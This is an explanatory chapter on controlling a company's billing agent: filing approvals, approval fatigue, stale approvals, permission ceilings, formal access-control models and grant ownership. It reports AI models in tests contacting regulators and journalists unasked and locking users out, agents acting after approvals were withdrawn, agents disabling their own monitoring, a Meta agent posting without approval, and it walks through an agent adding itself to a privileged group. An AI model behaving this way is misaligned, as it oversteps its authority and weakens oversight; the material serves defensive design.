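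An agent can prepare the figures for a listed company's quarterly and annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each report themselves. They must state that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement. They can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report.

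The SEC also controls who may submit filings. Its rule *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024), mandatory since September 2025, requires each person who files through the EDGAR system to sign in with their own account. The company must authorize that person, and most companies need at least two account administrators, who confirm the list of authorized people every year. Software can also submit filings, but it needs both a token for the company and an individual's token, which expires after 30 days.

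These rules identify a person for each filing without ensuring that the person has read it. If a billing clerk gave an agent both tokens, the agent could file all month under the clerk's name. A company therefore needs its own separation between drafting and submitting:

1. The billing agent reads the month's records and writes a draft. It has no credential for the filing site.
2. Ordinary code compares the draft's totals with the billing database.
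3. A compliance officer reads the draft and approves it. The system records a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
4. The broker that holds the filing password submits the file only if its fingerprint matches.

Code adds up refunds better than the officer can, so the officer can concentrate on matters that need judgment, such as whether a billing fault belongs in this month's report and whether the explanation of it is fair.

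### Reports that nobody asked for

An agent might also report something to an outside authority without being asked. In one of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, the model worked as an agent for a fictional drug company, found evidence of falsified clinical trial data, and emailed US regulators about it. In similar tests it sometimes contacted journalists or locked users out of systems. The testers had instructed the model to act boldly or take initiative, but had not asked it to contact anyone.

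Later tests in 2025 found the same behavior in other companies' models. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that whistleblowing rates varied widely between model families. Telling the agent to act morally raised the rates, while a more complex task, more tools and a detailed workflow lowered them. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that models sometimes tried to expose plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy.

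Models from 2026 seem more reluctant to do things nobody requested. When the user's instruction no longer asked for the proposed action, all ten models in Pochampally's study became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to take it. These results are encouraging, but the scenarios involved ordinary tasks such as calendar changes, with no evidence of a crime, and the models only judged a proposed action. The study therefore doesn't show what these models would do if they found fraud in a ledger.

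The billing agent will see many transactions that look like fraud, such as duplicate charges and refunds to employees. If it can email anyone, it could send customers' records and a mistaken accusation to the regulator. Its email tool should therefore send only to the customer on the ticket and a few internal addresses. One of those addresses should belong to someone outside the billing department, such as an internal auditor, so that if the agent reports a real problem, the people responsible for it aren't the only ones who read the report.

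### Do people catch bad requests?

Many companies already ask for approval less often than they used to. The 70% in Zorz's report who let agents act without sign-off were referring to actions that would have needed it a year earlier, so they may still require approval for other actions. Of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in that October 2026 survey, about three in ten would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work. Roughly a quarter had seen an agent start an action that nobody had approved. The security company Illumio, which has a commercial interest in the subject, published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Similarly, over half of the 3,600 decision-makers in a larger survey said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

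Evidence from Claude Code suggests that people often don't use approvals to stop many mistakes, so dropping some approvals may not be a serious loss. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Accepting that many could be right, since most requests are probably for harmless commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, but they suggest that people read a plan more carefully than a command that comes late in a long series of prompts.

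Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones.

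The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was replacing most prompts with auto mode, an automated check by another model. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

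A simple calculation shows why fatigue matters. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is wrong, $L$ the loss if it goes through, $d$ the share of wrong requests that a reviewer catches, and $c$ the cost of a review. The review pays for itself if

$$d \, p \, L > c.$$

Suppose one refund in 200 is wrong, a supervisor catches half of the wrong ones, and each review takes 60 cents' worth of time. Reviewing a $100 refund would save 25 cents on average, less than the review costs, while reviewing an $800 refund would save $2. But if the supervisor caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, reviewing an $800 refund would save 54 cents and wouldn't be worthwhile either. Asking the supervisor to review small refunds too could reduce their attention enough that reviewing large ones would no longer be worthwhile.

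People also look for ways to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a safer "always allow" option that covers only a limited range of actions, so the system asks again when the agent goes beyond it. With this option, the system could allow 41.9% of tool calls without asking, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to the ordinary choice. The billing supervisor could similarly approve all refunds of up to $40 each to listed customers for one known outage.

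An automated check can also handle routine approvals. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews anything that affects other teams.

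### When the request doesn't match the action

Even a careful reviewer can approve the wrong thing if the approval request is inaccurate. Many coding agents write the description the user sees, so a hijacked agent can describe a harmful command as a harmless one. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) argues that a separate program should build the request from the actual action, show it where the agent can't alter it, and tie the approval to that exact action.

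This is difficult for shell commands because their effects are hard to predict. Weng's prototype marks any command it can't interpret as uninspectable. It let 10% of 1,330 known misuses of trusted programs through without a warning, but it marked 87% of 28,798 ordinary commands as uninspectable. A person who received all those warnings would soon stop reading them. The same idea works much better for `create_refund`, since an invoice number and an amount describe what will happen.

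Products have made this kind of mistake without an attacker rewriting the description. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command in a different folder or with arguments the display had left out. In the other five, the approval matched the action at first, but something changed before the action ran, such as the contents of an approved script.

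### Approvals that go stale

An action that was within a limit when the agent requested approval may exceed it by the time a person answers. Suppose the billing agent has paid out $4,300 of its $5,000 daily limit when it asks a supervisor to approve a $600 refund. Before the supervisor answers, smaller refunds bring the total to $4,800, so the $600 refund would now take it to $5,400. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with a shared spending limit. The system can either reserve the $600 when it sends the request or check the limit again after the supervisor answers.

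The supervisor may also withdraw an approval after learning something new. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. In each of 36 runs, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts after the agent had begun. The table shows how often the agent completed the task anyway:

| Model | No signal | Agent gets a notice | Agent can check the status |
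|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of the tasks. Many of the failures in the first column were unavoidable, since the agent had no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead eight times and Sonnet nine times. A notice nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models, but only when it arrived before they acted. A status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, because the others often didn't use it.

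The reliable solution is for the service to check the approval in the same step that makes the change. For a refund over $200, the billing database would confirm that the approval is still in force, that the invoice and amount match what the supervisor saw, and that the customer's balance hasn't changed. Santos-Grueiro found that this check added less than a millisecond of delay.

A single approval has to meet all the requirements. Suppose one supervisor approves a $250 refund on Monday. On Tuesday, a new payment changes the invoice balance, and a second supervisor approves the same refund based on the new balance, then withdraws that approval. Only Monday's approval is still in force, and it was based on the old balance. A system that checked separately for an approval in force and an approval based on the current balance would find both and issue the refund, even though neither approval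 is valid.

An expiry time on approvals helps, but it's hard to choose well. *Approved Too Late* (2026) found that the share of decisions that would have changed after the same delay ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across five simulated systems. An approval of a report on a finished month can last until the end of the day, but an approval of a refund should lapse as soon as the customer's balance changes.

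Asking for every approval again after each change can leave tasks unfinished. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on tasks whose conditions changed partway through, with a limit of four answers from the user. Reusing old approvals led to many unsafe actions, and only 25.0% of tasks ended both safely and successfully. Asking for every approval again was safe but also completed only 25.0% of tasks, because the four answers ran out. A system that asked only about what had changed completed 91.7%.

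### What a good request shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways of presenting an approval request. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a request that shows only the next step looks harmless.

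In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact arguments reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. Participants approved the fewest, 24.2%, when the display contained the same facts as the log but stated the overall consequence in one place, with links to the evidence. The study was too small to show that this layout was better than the log. With this layout, participants also rejected slightly more safe requests than with the short description and took about twice as long, 33 seconds compared with 16.

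These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers, even with the plainest prompt. Reviewing requests was their only task, and half the requests were bad, while a developer busy with other work rarely sees a dangerous command. The study therefore probably shows the best such displays can achieve, and the volunteers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend showing the target, the values, the timing, the identity of the content and any conditions that must hold. Wang and colleagues would add losses that follow from the action. In their example, a traveller who agrees to pay a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate also has to agree to lose the remaining $152. For the billing agent's monthly report, a request might look like this:

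```text
SUBMIT THE NOVEMBER BILLING REPORT?         Expires today at 17:00

Recipient      The regulator's filing site
File           report-2026-11.pdf, 14 pages [open]
Fingerprint    7c1e 90ab
Rule           One report a month, for the month just ended
Totals         Report:    1,204 refunds, $61,380
               Database:  1,204 refunds, $61,380
Unusual        Refunds are 12% higher than in October [see why]
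Not checked    Whether 37 disputed refunds belong in this report
Consequence    The regulator keeps this version even if we correct it

[Approve]   [Return with a comment]   [Refuse]
```

Ordinary code fills in every line from the file, the register and the database, because a summary by the agent could repeat its mistake. The line about disputed refunds matters most because it shows the compliance officer where to spend time. The option to return the draft is also useful. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some systems let the reviewer edit the action or attach a comment. Any edit creates a new file with a new fingerprint, so the officer must approve that version before the broker will send it. If nobody answers by 17:00, the report stays a draft, and the officer's deputy gets a reminder while there's still time to file it by hand.

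## What if the agent can change access controls?

Most mistakes the billing agent can make have a maximum cost. A wrong refund costs the company at most $1,000, and the daily limit is $5,000. A wrong group change has no maximum, because the damage depends on everything the group's members can do, including anything they are given permission to do later. Group changes can also let the agent get around the other limits. For example, refunds over $200 need a supervisor's approval, but an agent that can choose who is a supervisor can avoid that rule.

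Some agents that deal with the public can already change who has access to an account. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) describes how people persuaded Meta's support chatbot to give them control of other users' Instagram accounts.

### From one group to every table

Suppose the billing agent's directory account can edit every group in the company instead of just two. Each night, a program gives every member of the directory's `data-engineering` group a database role that can write to any table. The agent is trying to correct an old invoice, but its database login doesn't allow that.

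1. The agent adds its own login to `data-engineering`. The directory accepts the change because the agent's account can edit every group.
2. That night, the program gives the agent's login the group's role.
3. In the morning, the agent can correct the invoice. It can also write to the payroll tables.

Every system followed its rules, yet nobody decided to let the agent write to payroll.

A permission ceiling can break this chain. It is a fixed limit on what a principal can ever do, and the principal cannot edit it. AWS's permission boundary is an example. The agent may acquire permissions beyond the ceiling, but it can't use them. If the ceiling allows the agent's login only to read billing records and issue refunds, the first two steps succeed and the third fails. PostgreSQL has no such feature, so the company would have to build the ceiling into the nightly program. The program could stop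 the chain at step 2 by not giving new roles to any agent's login.

This ceiling covers only the agent's own login. If the agent adds a colleague or another agent to `data-engineering`, the new member still gets the role. The directory therefore also needs a fixed list of the groups the agent can edit, which stops the chain at step 1.

Microsoft's directory service, Entra, limits the permissions agents can hold. According to Microsoft, agents can't hold the roles that manage all users or assign other roles, and they can't receive some permissions even if an administrator consents. Agents also can't join groups that can carry Entra roles, but that rule wouldn't stop the chain above, because `data-engineering` gets its permissions from the database and not from Entra. Microsoft describes the roles it does allow as lower-privileged, but they include administrator of a company's email and of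 its shared files. Most agents need tighter limits, which the company using them has to set.

### Can a right ever reach the wrong account?

The chain above has three steps, but a large company has thousands of groups and far longer chains. A program that could check them all would help. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines whether such a program is possible.

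They represent permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a person or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects are also objects, since one subject can have rights over another. The cell $M[s,o]$ contains the rights that subject $s$ has over object $o$. Part of the fictional company's matrix might look like this, with rows for the groups because they pass their rights to their members:

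| | `billing-desk` | `data-engineering` | Payroll table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | edit | edit | |
| `billing-desk` | | | |
| `data-engineering` | | | write |

The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out one or more of six basic operations, which add or delete a right, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. In this notation, the first two steps of the chain become a single command:

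```text
command join(agent, group, table)
    if   edit  in (agent, group)
    and  write in (group, table)
    then enter write into (agent, table)
end
```

When the agent runs this command with `data-engineering` and the payroll table, "write" appears in the empty cell at the top right.

The safety question is whether a right can spread to somewhere it shouldn't be. Given a starting matrix $M_0$, is there any sequence of commands

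$$M_0 \to M_1 \to \dots \to M_k$$

that puts the right $r$ into a cell that didn't contain it before? Harrison and colleagues also show how to ask this about one object, such as the payroll table.

If we ask whether someone else could gain access to the payroll table, the answer is often an unhelpful yes, because whoever controls the table can always grant it. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted subjects from the access matrix before asking. At the fictional company, that would be Maria Teller, the head of IT security. The billing agent should stay in the matrix, however well it has behaved, because a planted instruction could make it run any command available to it.

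Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof constructs a protection system that behaves like a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and state, and an "own" right links each subject to the next. Each step of the machine is a command that deletes some rights, adds others, and creates a new subject when the machine reaches unused tape. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Predicting whether that right will appear therefore requires predicting whether the machine will finish, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that for every machine.

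The result rules out a single method for all systems, but not an answer for a particular company's directory. Harrison and colleagues also found restricted systems in which a program can always find the answer. One kind allows only one basic operation per command. They considered it too limited to be realistic, since even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations. (Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard the question is for these systems.) Another kind has no commands that create subjects or objects. In the worst case, the time a program needs to find the answer for these systems probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

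### A model with a fast answer

The same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that even simple protection rules can "interact in extremely complex ways", and that informal arguments often overlook details an attacker can use. They studied a system simple enough to analyse quickly, now known as the take-grant model. It represents subjects and objects as points in a graph, much like a map of an agent's permissions, and allows only four changes:

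- Take: if A has the "take" right over B, A can copy any right that B has.
- Grant: if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- Create: A can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- Remove: A can give up its own rights over something.

Rights can spread in surprising ways under these rules. Suppose the IT agent has the take right over the billing agent, perhaps because it can read the billing agent's stored credentials. It might seem that authority can flow only from the billing agent to the IT agent. But if the two cooperate, the billing agent can also gain the IT agent's right to administer staff laptops:

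1. The billing agent creates a folder and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. The IT agent uses its take right over the billing agent to copy the grant right over the folder.
3. The IT agent grants the folder its right to administer laptops, which in practice might mean leaving a credential there.
4. The billing agent takes that right from the folder.

The direction of a take or grant link therefore doesn't matter when the subjects at both ends cooperate. If every node in the graph is a person or an agent, one subject can gain another's right whenever a chain of these links, in any direction, connects them. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, because it examines each link once. Passive objects such as files add conditions on the chain, but the check is just as fast.

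Assuming that everyone cooperates may be too pessimistic for honest staff, but it is reasonable for two agents that could read the same planted instructions.

### Which commands should the agent have?

No general method can answer the safety question when designers can invent any commands they like, but there is a fast method when the only commands are the four take-grant rules. A company can rarely redesign its directory, but it can choose which of the directory's commands an agent may use. It should keep removing commands from that list until someone can answer the safety question for the ones that remain.

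The billing agent needs only two commands. One adds a member of the current billing staff to `billing-desk` or `billing-read-only`, and the other removes a member from either group. The agent can't create accounts or groups, put one group inside another, appoint a group's owner, or change what a group can do. If the company has 30 billing staff, the agent can create at most 60 memberships across the two groups. A script can list everything those people could do if all 60 existed, including any changes they could make to other people's access.

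The script can ignore removals as long as removing someone from a group never gives them more access. That is usually true, but some companies use groups to deny access, so taking a person out of a "blocked" group lets them back in. The agent shouldn't be able to edit such groups. A hijacked agent could also remove clerks from `billing-desk` and prevent them from working. The safety question doesn't cover this harm, but the limit of five changes a day keeps it manageable.

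The script's answer is valid only until someone changes what the two groups can do. If an engineer gives `billing-desk` write access to every table, each clerk the agent adds will get that access too, even though the agent's own permissions haven't changed. Putting `billing-desk` inside `data-engineering` would have the same effect. The script has to run again before either change takes effect.

### Adding one clerk to one group

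Suppose Omar Said joins the billing desk on 7 December. In the safest arrangement, the agent can only propose the change, and a separate program applies it. The agent reads the request and writes a proposal:

```yaml
proposal: 311
from: billing-agent
change: add omar.said to billing-desk
reason: starts on the billing desk on 7 December
ends: 2027-03-07
gives: read every billing ticket and invoice
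```

Ordinary code fills in the last line from the group's current permissions. The program that applies changes works like the broker for filings and holds the credential for `billing-agent-groups` where the agent can't get it. It checks that the group is one of the two permitted, that Omar is on the list of billing staff, that the day's limit hasn't been reached, and that the billing manager approved this exact proposal. A hijacked agent can still write bad proposals, but it can't carry them out itself.

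One approval is enough for Omar, because `billing-desk` has limited access. Two people should approve any change to the ceiling, such as adding a third group to the agent's list. If each reviewer independently catches half of the bad requests, together they catch 75%, but they catch only 50% if the second reviewer just agrees with the first. The system should therefore hide the first decision until the second person has decided. Changes to the ceiling are rare, so approval fatigue is less of a concern than for refunds.

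The agent must not be able to choose its own approvers. If the system finds them by looking up the members of a group called `billing-managers`, the agent must not be able to change that group. It also must not be able to change anything else that could alter its limits, including its own grants, the register's files, the code of the program that applies changes, and the settings for its logs and alerts. Protecting the log settings matters even if nobody attacks the agent. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. The directory should send its logs straight to storage that the agent can't edit or delete.

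Omar's membership ends on 7 March unless the billing manager renews it. A scheduled job running under another account removes expired members, so the agent can't extend a membership by failing to remove someone. This limits how long a mistaken addition lasts.

The directory also needs to send an alert for every change to the two groups or to the ceiling, whoever makes it. An alert that depends on recognising the agent could miss changes, because Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. Microsoft explains that changes made by an agent's identity appear under service principals, the identities that programs use, while changes made through an agent's user account look like any other user's. A script can match each change to an approved proposal, put the matches in a daily list, and immediately alert the person on duty if a change has no proposal.

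These precautions may seem excessive for a task that takes an administrator about a minute. Many companies could use ordinary code instead of the agent to add everyone the personnel system lists as billing staff. The agent is useful mainly for requests that arrive as messages, such as "Omar needs access from Monday", and it can turn those into proposals without being able to change the directory.

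### An administrator role that covered too much

A ceiling also depends on the people who administer agents. Entra has a role for them called Agent ID Administrator, which Microsoft's documentation limited to agents' identities. But in April 2026 the security company Silverfort reported in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* that someone with the role had been able to become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents, and then sign in as the programs they belonged to. If one of those programs had administrative rights over the whole directory, the person gained those rights too.

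Silverfort suggests that the flaw arose because Entra implements some agent identities as a type of service principal, and the check on the role's permissions didn't distinguish that type from other service principals. Microsoft confirmed the behavior on 26 March and had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. Such attempts now fail with a "Forbidden" error, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

Silverfort sells identity protection, but the flaw was almost certainly real, since Microsoft fixed it and paid a bounty. The danger it posed is harder to judge. Few of Silverfort's customers used the role yet, but about 99% of them had at least one privileged service principal worth taking over. Agent ID Administrator isn't on Microsoft's current list of roles that agents may hold, so the main risk came from a person with the role or someone who had stolen that person's account.

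An administrator who relied on the documentation would have recorded the wrong limits for this role, just as PocketOS was wrong about its Railway token. Teller's team should therefore repeat September's test of the payroll group after directory updates, and run a similar test on the accounts of the people who manage the agent.

### The exposure at Meta

In March 2026, an agent at Meta helped cause a serious data exposure, apparently without changing any permissions itself. The Information based its article *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* on internal messages and an incident report. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

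According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked the question followed the agent's advice, and doing so gave some engineers access to systems they weren't supposed to see. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) also attributes the exposure to an employee following inaccurate advice. The access lasted about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled", and Engadget reports that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

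ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* gives a different account, in which the engineer who asked the question also ran the agent, and the agent's post itself opened access to the data. The first account is more likely to be right, because ComplexDiscovery relied on other outlets' summaries and several reports agree that an employee acted on the advice. Meta hasn't published a detailed account.

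If an employee made the change, tighter permissions for the agent would have helped only a little. Without permission to post, the agent couldn't have published its answer, but the engineer might have read the same advice and passed it on. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro (*Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*) that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". One employee's action was also enough to expose a great deal of data, and his explanation leaves out that part of the cause. Engadget adds that Meta's internal report mentioned further problems without specifying them.

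The billing agent could cause a similar exposure even without access to the directory. Suppose an IT administrator asks it why a clerk can't open an invoice, and it recommends adding the clerk to the finance group. The administrator has permission to do that and may well follow the advice. The limits on the agent's account wouldn't apply, but a rule that two people must approve every addition to the finance group would still block the change until someone else had reviewed it.

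## Who owns the decision to grant access?

Two reviewers can block a bad addition to the finance group, but each is responsible only for that change. Someone, called the grant owner in the register, must also be responsible for the standing permission that lets the billing agent propose group changes. Without a grant owner, people tend to assume that the person responsible is whoever runs the agent or whoever last clicked "approve". After an incident, both can truthfully say that they never decided to give the agent that access.

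### Five roles around one agent

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to a tool call in layers, from the person who makes the request down to the service that carries it out. The layer below the person is the operator, an organisation that configures the agent, provides its credentials and "assumes operational responsibility". These layers are enough to trace a request through software, but they don't show whom to call when the agent has too much access, because several people with different powers work for the operator.

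Inside a company, it helps to separate five roles. The resource owner decides who may use a system or a set of data. The operator is the person who runs the agent, installs its updates and watches for faults. The user gives the agent a particular task, and the approver consents to a particular action. The grant owner is accountable for the agent's standing permission and can narrow or revoke it.

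| Role | Refunds | Monthly report | Group changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Ruth Hallam, finance director | Colin Brandt, head of compliance | Maria Teller, head of IT security, for the directory; Hallam for the invoices that members can read |
| Operator | Peter Lang, billing systems | Lang | Lang |
| User | The customer who wrote the ticket, or the clerk Ana Ruiz | Nobody; a schedule starts the task | The manager who asks for access |
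| Approver | A billing supervisor, above $200 | A compliance officer | The billing manager |
| Grant owner | Hallam | Brandt | Teller |

Hallam is both resource owner and grant owner for refunds. That is usually fine, since someone who controls a resource has good reason to limit an agent's access to it. Lang shouldn't own any of the grants, because managers judge an operator by whether the agent finishes its work, and the quickest way to fix a refused call is to grant more access.

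Lang still needs the power to stop the agent in an emergency. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice in August 2026 calling for named responsibility for an agent's operations and the ability to intervene. A company could follow that advice by naming Lang and still have nobody responsible for what the agent can access.

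### A grant that crosses two departments

Permission to change groups involves both IT and finance. Teller controls the directory, but a new member of `billing-desk` can read invoices, which are Hallam's responsibility.

Suppose Hallam agrees in September that billing staff may read invoices containing names and amounts. In November, the billing system starts showing customers' bank details on the same screen. The directory hasn't changed, so Teller has no reason to review the grant again. Hallam may know about the bank details but doesn't see who joins the group. The agent keeps proposing new members under an agreement that doesn't cover bank details.

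The grant should have one owner and require the other department's consent. Making Teller and Hallam joint owners would probably make the problem worse, because each could expect the other to do the review. Teller owns the grant because she can disable the agent's directory account within minutes. Hallam must consent before the grant starts and before each renewal, and any change to what an invoice shows cancels that consent. Either of them can stop the grant alone. If they disagree about restarting it, it stays suspended until someone senior to both decides.

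### Attaching a name to a grant

The register needs to name one person as the owner of each grant, even though a team can do much of the owner's work. If it lists a shared mailbox instead, several people may receive the reminder to review a grant, and each can assume that a colleague will deal with it.

The owner also has to read the entry and then accept the grant using their own login. Software makes this step easy to skip. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, the part of its directory service that manages agents' identities, requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose. If a user creates the identity through an application without naming a sponsor, that user usually becomes the sponsor automatically, so a developer could become accountable for an agent without deciding to.

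Brandt's acceptance of the filing grant might look like this:

```yaml
grant: G-014, submit the monthly billing report
owner: colin.brandt
accepted: 2026-09-30
may: [narrow, suspend, revoke]
known_gap: limits untested on the regulator's real site
deputy: judith.marsh
if_owner_leaves: deputy for 14 days, then suspend
```

The fourth line has to be true in the live system. Brandt needs a way to suspend the grant that works even if Lang is away or disagrees. Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent's identity and reversing its actions, just as they test any other feature. Brandt could suspend the grant on an ordinary day, confirm that the broker refuses a test submission, and record how long it took.

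The deputy, Judith Marsh, covers holidays and sudden absences. She can suspend or narrow the grant but can't renew or widen it, because someone covering for two weeks has little reason to study the grant closely.

Finally, the log has to connect each action with the grant that allowed it:

```text
2027-01-08 10:42:07   submit_report   2026-12   ALLOWED
agent      billing-agent 3.2, account billing-reports
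grant      G-014, version 3
owner      colin.brandt
approver   tom.ferris
receipt    88213
```

The log records the grant's owner and version at the time of each action because both can change. Otherwise, an investigator who looked up G-014 in June might find a new owner who had nothing to do with January's report. Brandt can also use the log to list everything the agent has done under the grant before deciding whether to renew it.

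This record also helps people outside the company. Surapani and colleagues argue that someone should be able to contest an agent's action afterwards, and that few documented systems reliably allow this. If a customer disputes a refund, the support desk can't change the rule that produced it, but it can use the grant number to send the complaint to Hallam, who can change the rule.

### What happens when an owner resigns

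Suppose Brandt resigns on Monday 4 January 2027 and leaves on Friday 29 January. The filing grant runs until 31 March, but its review is due on 1 February, the first working day after Brandt leaves.

1. The personnel system records the leaving date. That night, a script finds every grant that lists Brandt as owner or deputy and notifies Brandt, Marsh and Brandt's manager.
2. The manager proposes Helen Voss as the new owner. Voss reads the entry and the recent log, and learns that nobody has tested the limits on the regulator's real site. She can accept the grant, ask for narrower terms or decline it.
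3. On 29 January, the company closes Brandt's account and cancels any of his approvals that the agent hasn't used. An administrator changes the filing site's password in case Brandt knew it.
4. If Voss has accepted, she carries out the review on 1 February. If nobody has accepted, Marsh takes over for 14 days.
5. If there is still no owner on 12 February, the broker stops submitting reports. The agent can keep drafting them, and a compliance officer files them by hand.

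Whether to transfer or suspend a grant depends on whether a stopped agent or an unattended one would do more harm. The grant for group changes can be suspended as soon as Teller leaves, because an administrator can add clerks by hand. Suspending the refund grant would leave customers waiting for their money, so a deputy should take it over temporarily, while the daily limit caps the loss.

Passing each grant to the departing owner's manager avoids a gap in ownership, but it works badly when repeated. If that manager leaves too, the grants move up another level, and after a reorganisation one executive may own hundreds without having read any. The new owner should therefore have to accept each grant by a deadline, as Voss does.

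Owners who change jobs within the company are easier to miss than those who leave. If Brandt moved to the legal department, his account would stay open, and a script that searched only for closed accounts would leave him in charge of the filing grant. The script also has to look for changes of department and manager.

### What existing rules require

Existing rules require parts of this arrangement, but those most relevant to the billing agent stop short of one named person for each grant.

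NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. STIGViewer's *Account Management* reproduces its account management control, AC-2, which requires an organisation to assign account managers, specify each account's privileges and obtain approval before creating an account. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* lists service accounts among the types covered, so the control applies to an agent's login.

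Revision 5 of the catalogue also added a requirement to align account management with the organisation's process for people who leave (Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*). The organisation must notify account managers of departures and transfers within a period it chooses. The version for US criminal justice systems sets the period at one day (myctrl.tools). For systems whose failure would have a moderate or high impact, a further control requires automated support for managing accounts, which can include sending these notices (STIGViewer's *Automated System Account Management*). The account management control ensures that an account manager receives the notice about Brandt. But that manager may be a technician who opens and closes accounts without knowing why the agent needs them, and who therefore may not be able to judge whether the filing grant should continue.

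Another control in the catalogue, AC-5 (separation of duties), requires an organisation to identify duties that different people must perform and to set their access accordingly. NIST's example is that people who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit logs, and the organisation chooses the other duties to separate. For the billing agent, it would make sense to add that nobody approves their own request for a grant and that the operator owns no grants. NIST also plans versions of its controls for single agents and for multi-agent systems.

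PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to companies that handle card data, as the fictional company may when it refunds a customer's card. The standard has rules for "application and system accounts", which PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2025) defines as accounts that run processes or perform tasks, usually with elevated privileges. The billing agent's login fits this definition, although the definition doesn't mention AI. *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance*, from Delinea, which sells identity security products, also treats agents as subject to these rules.

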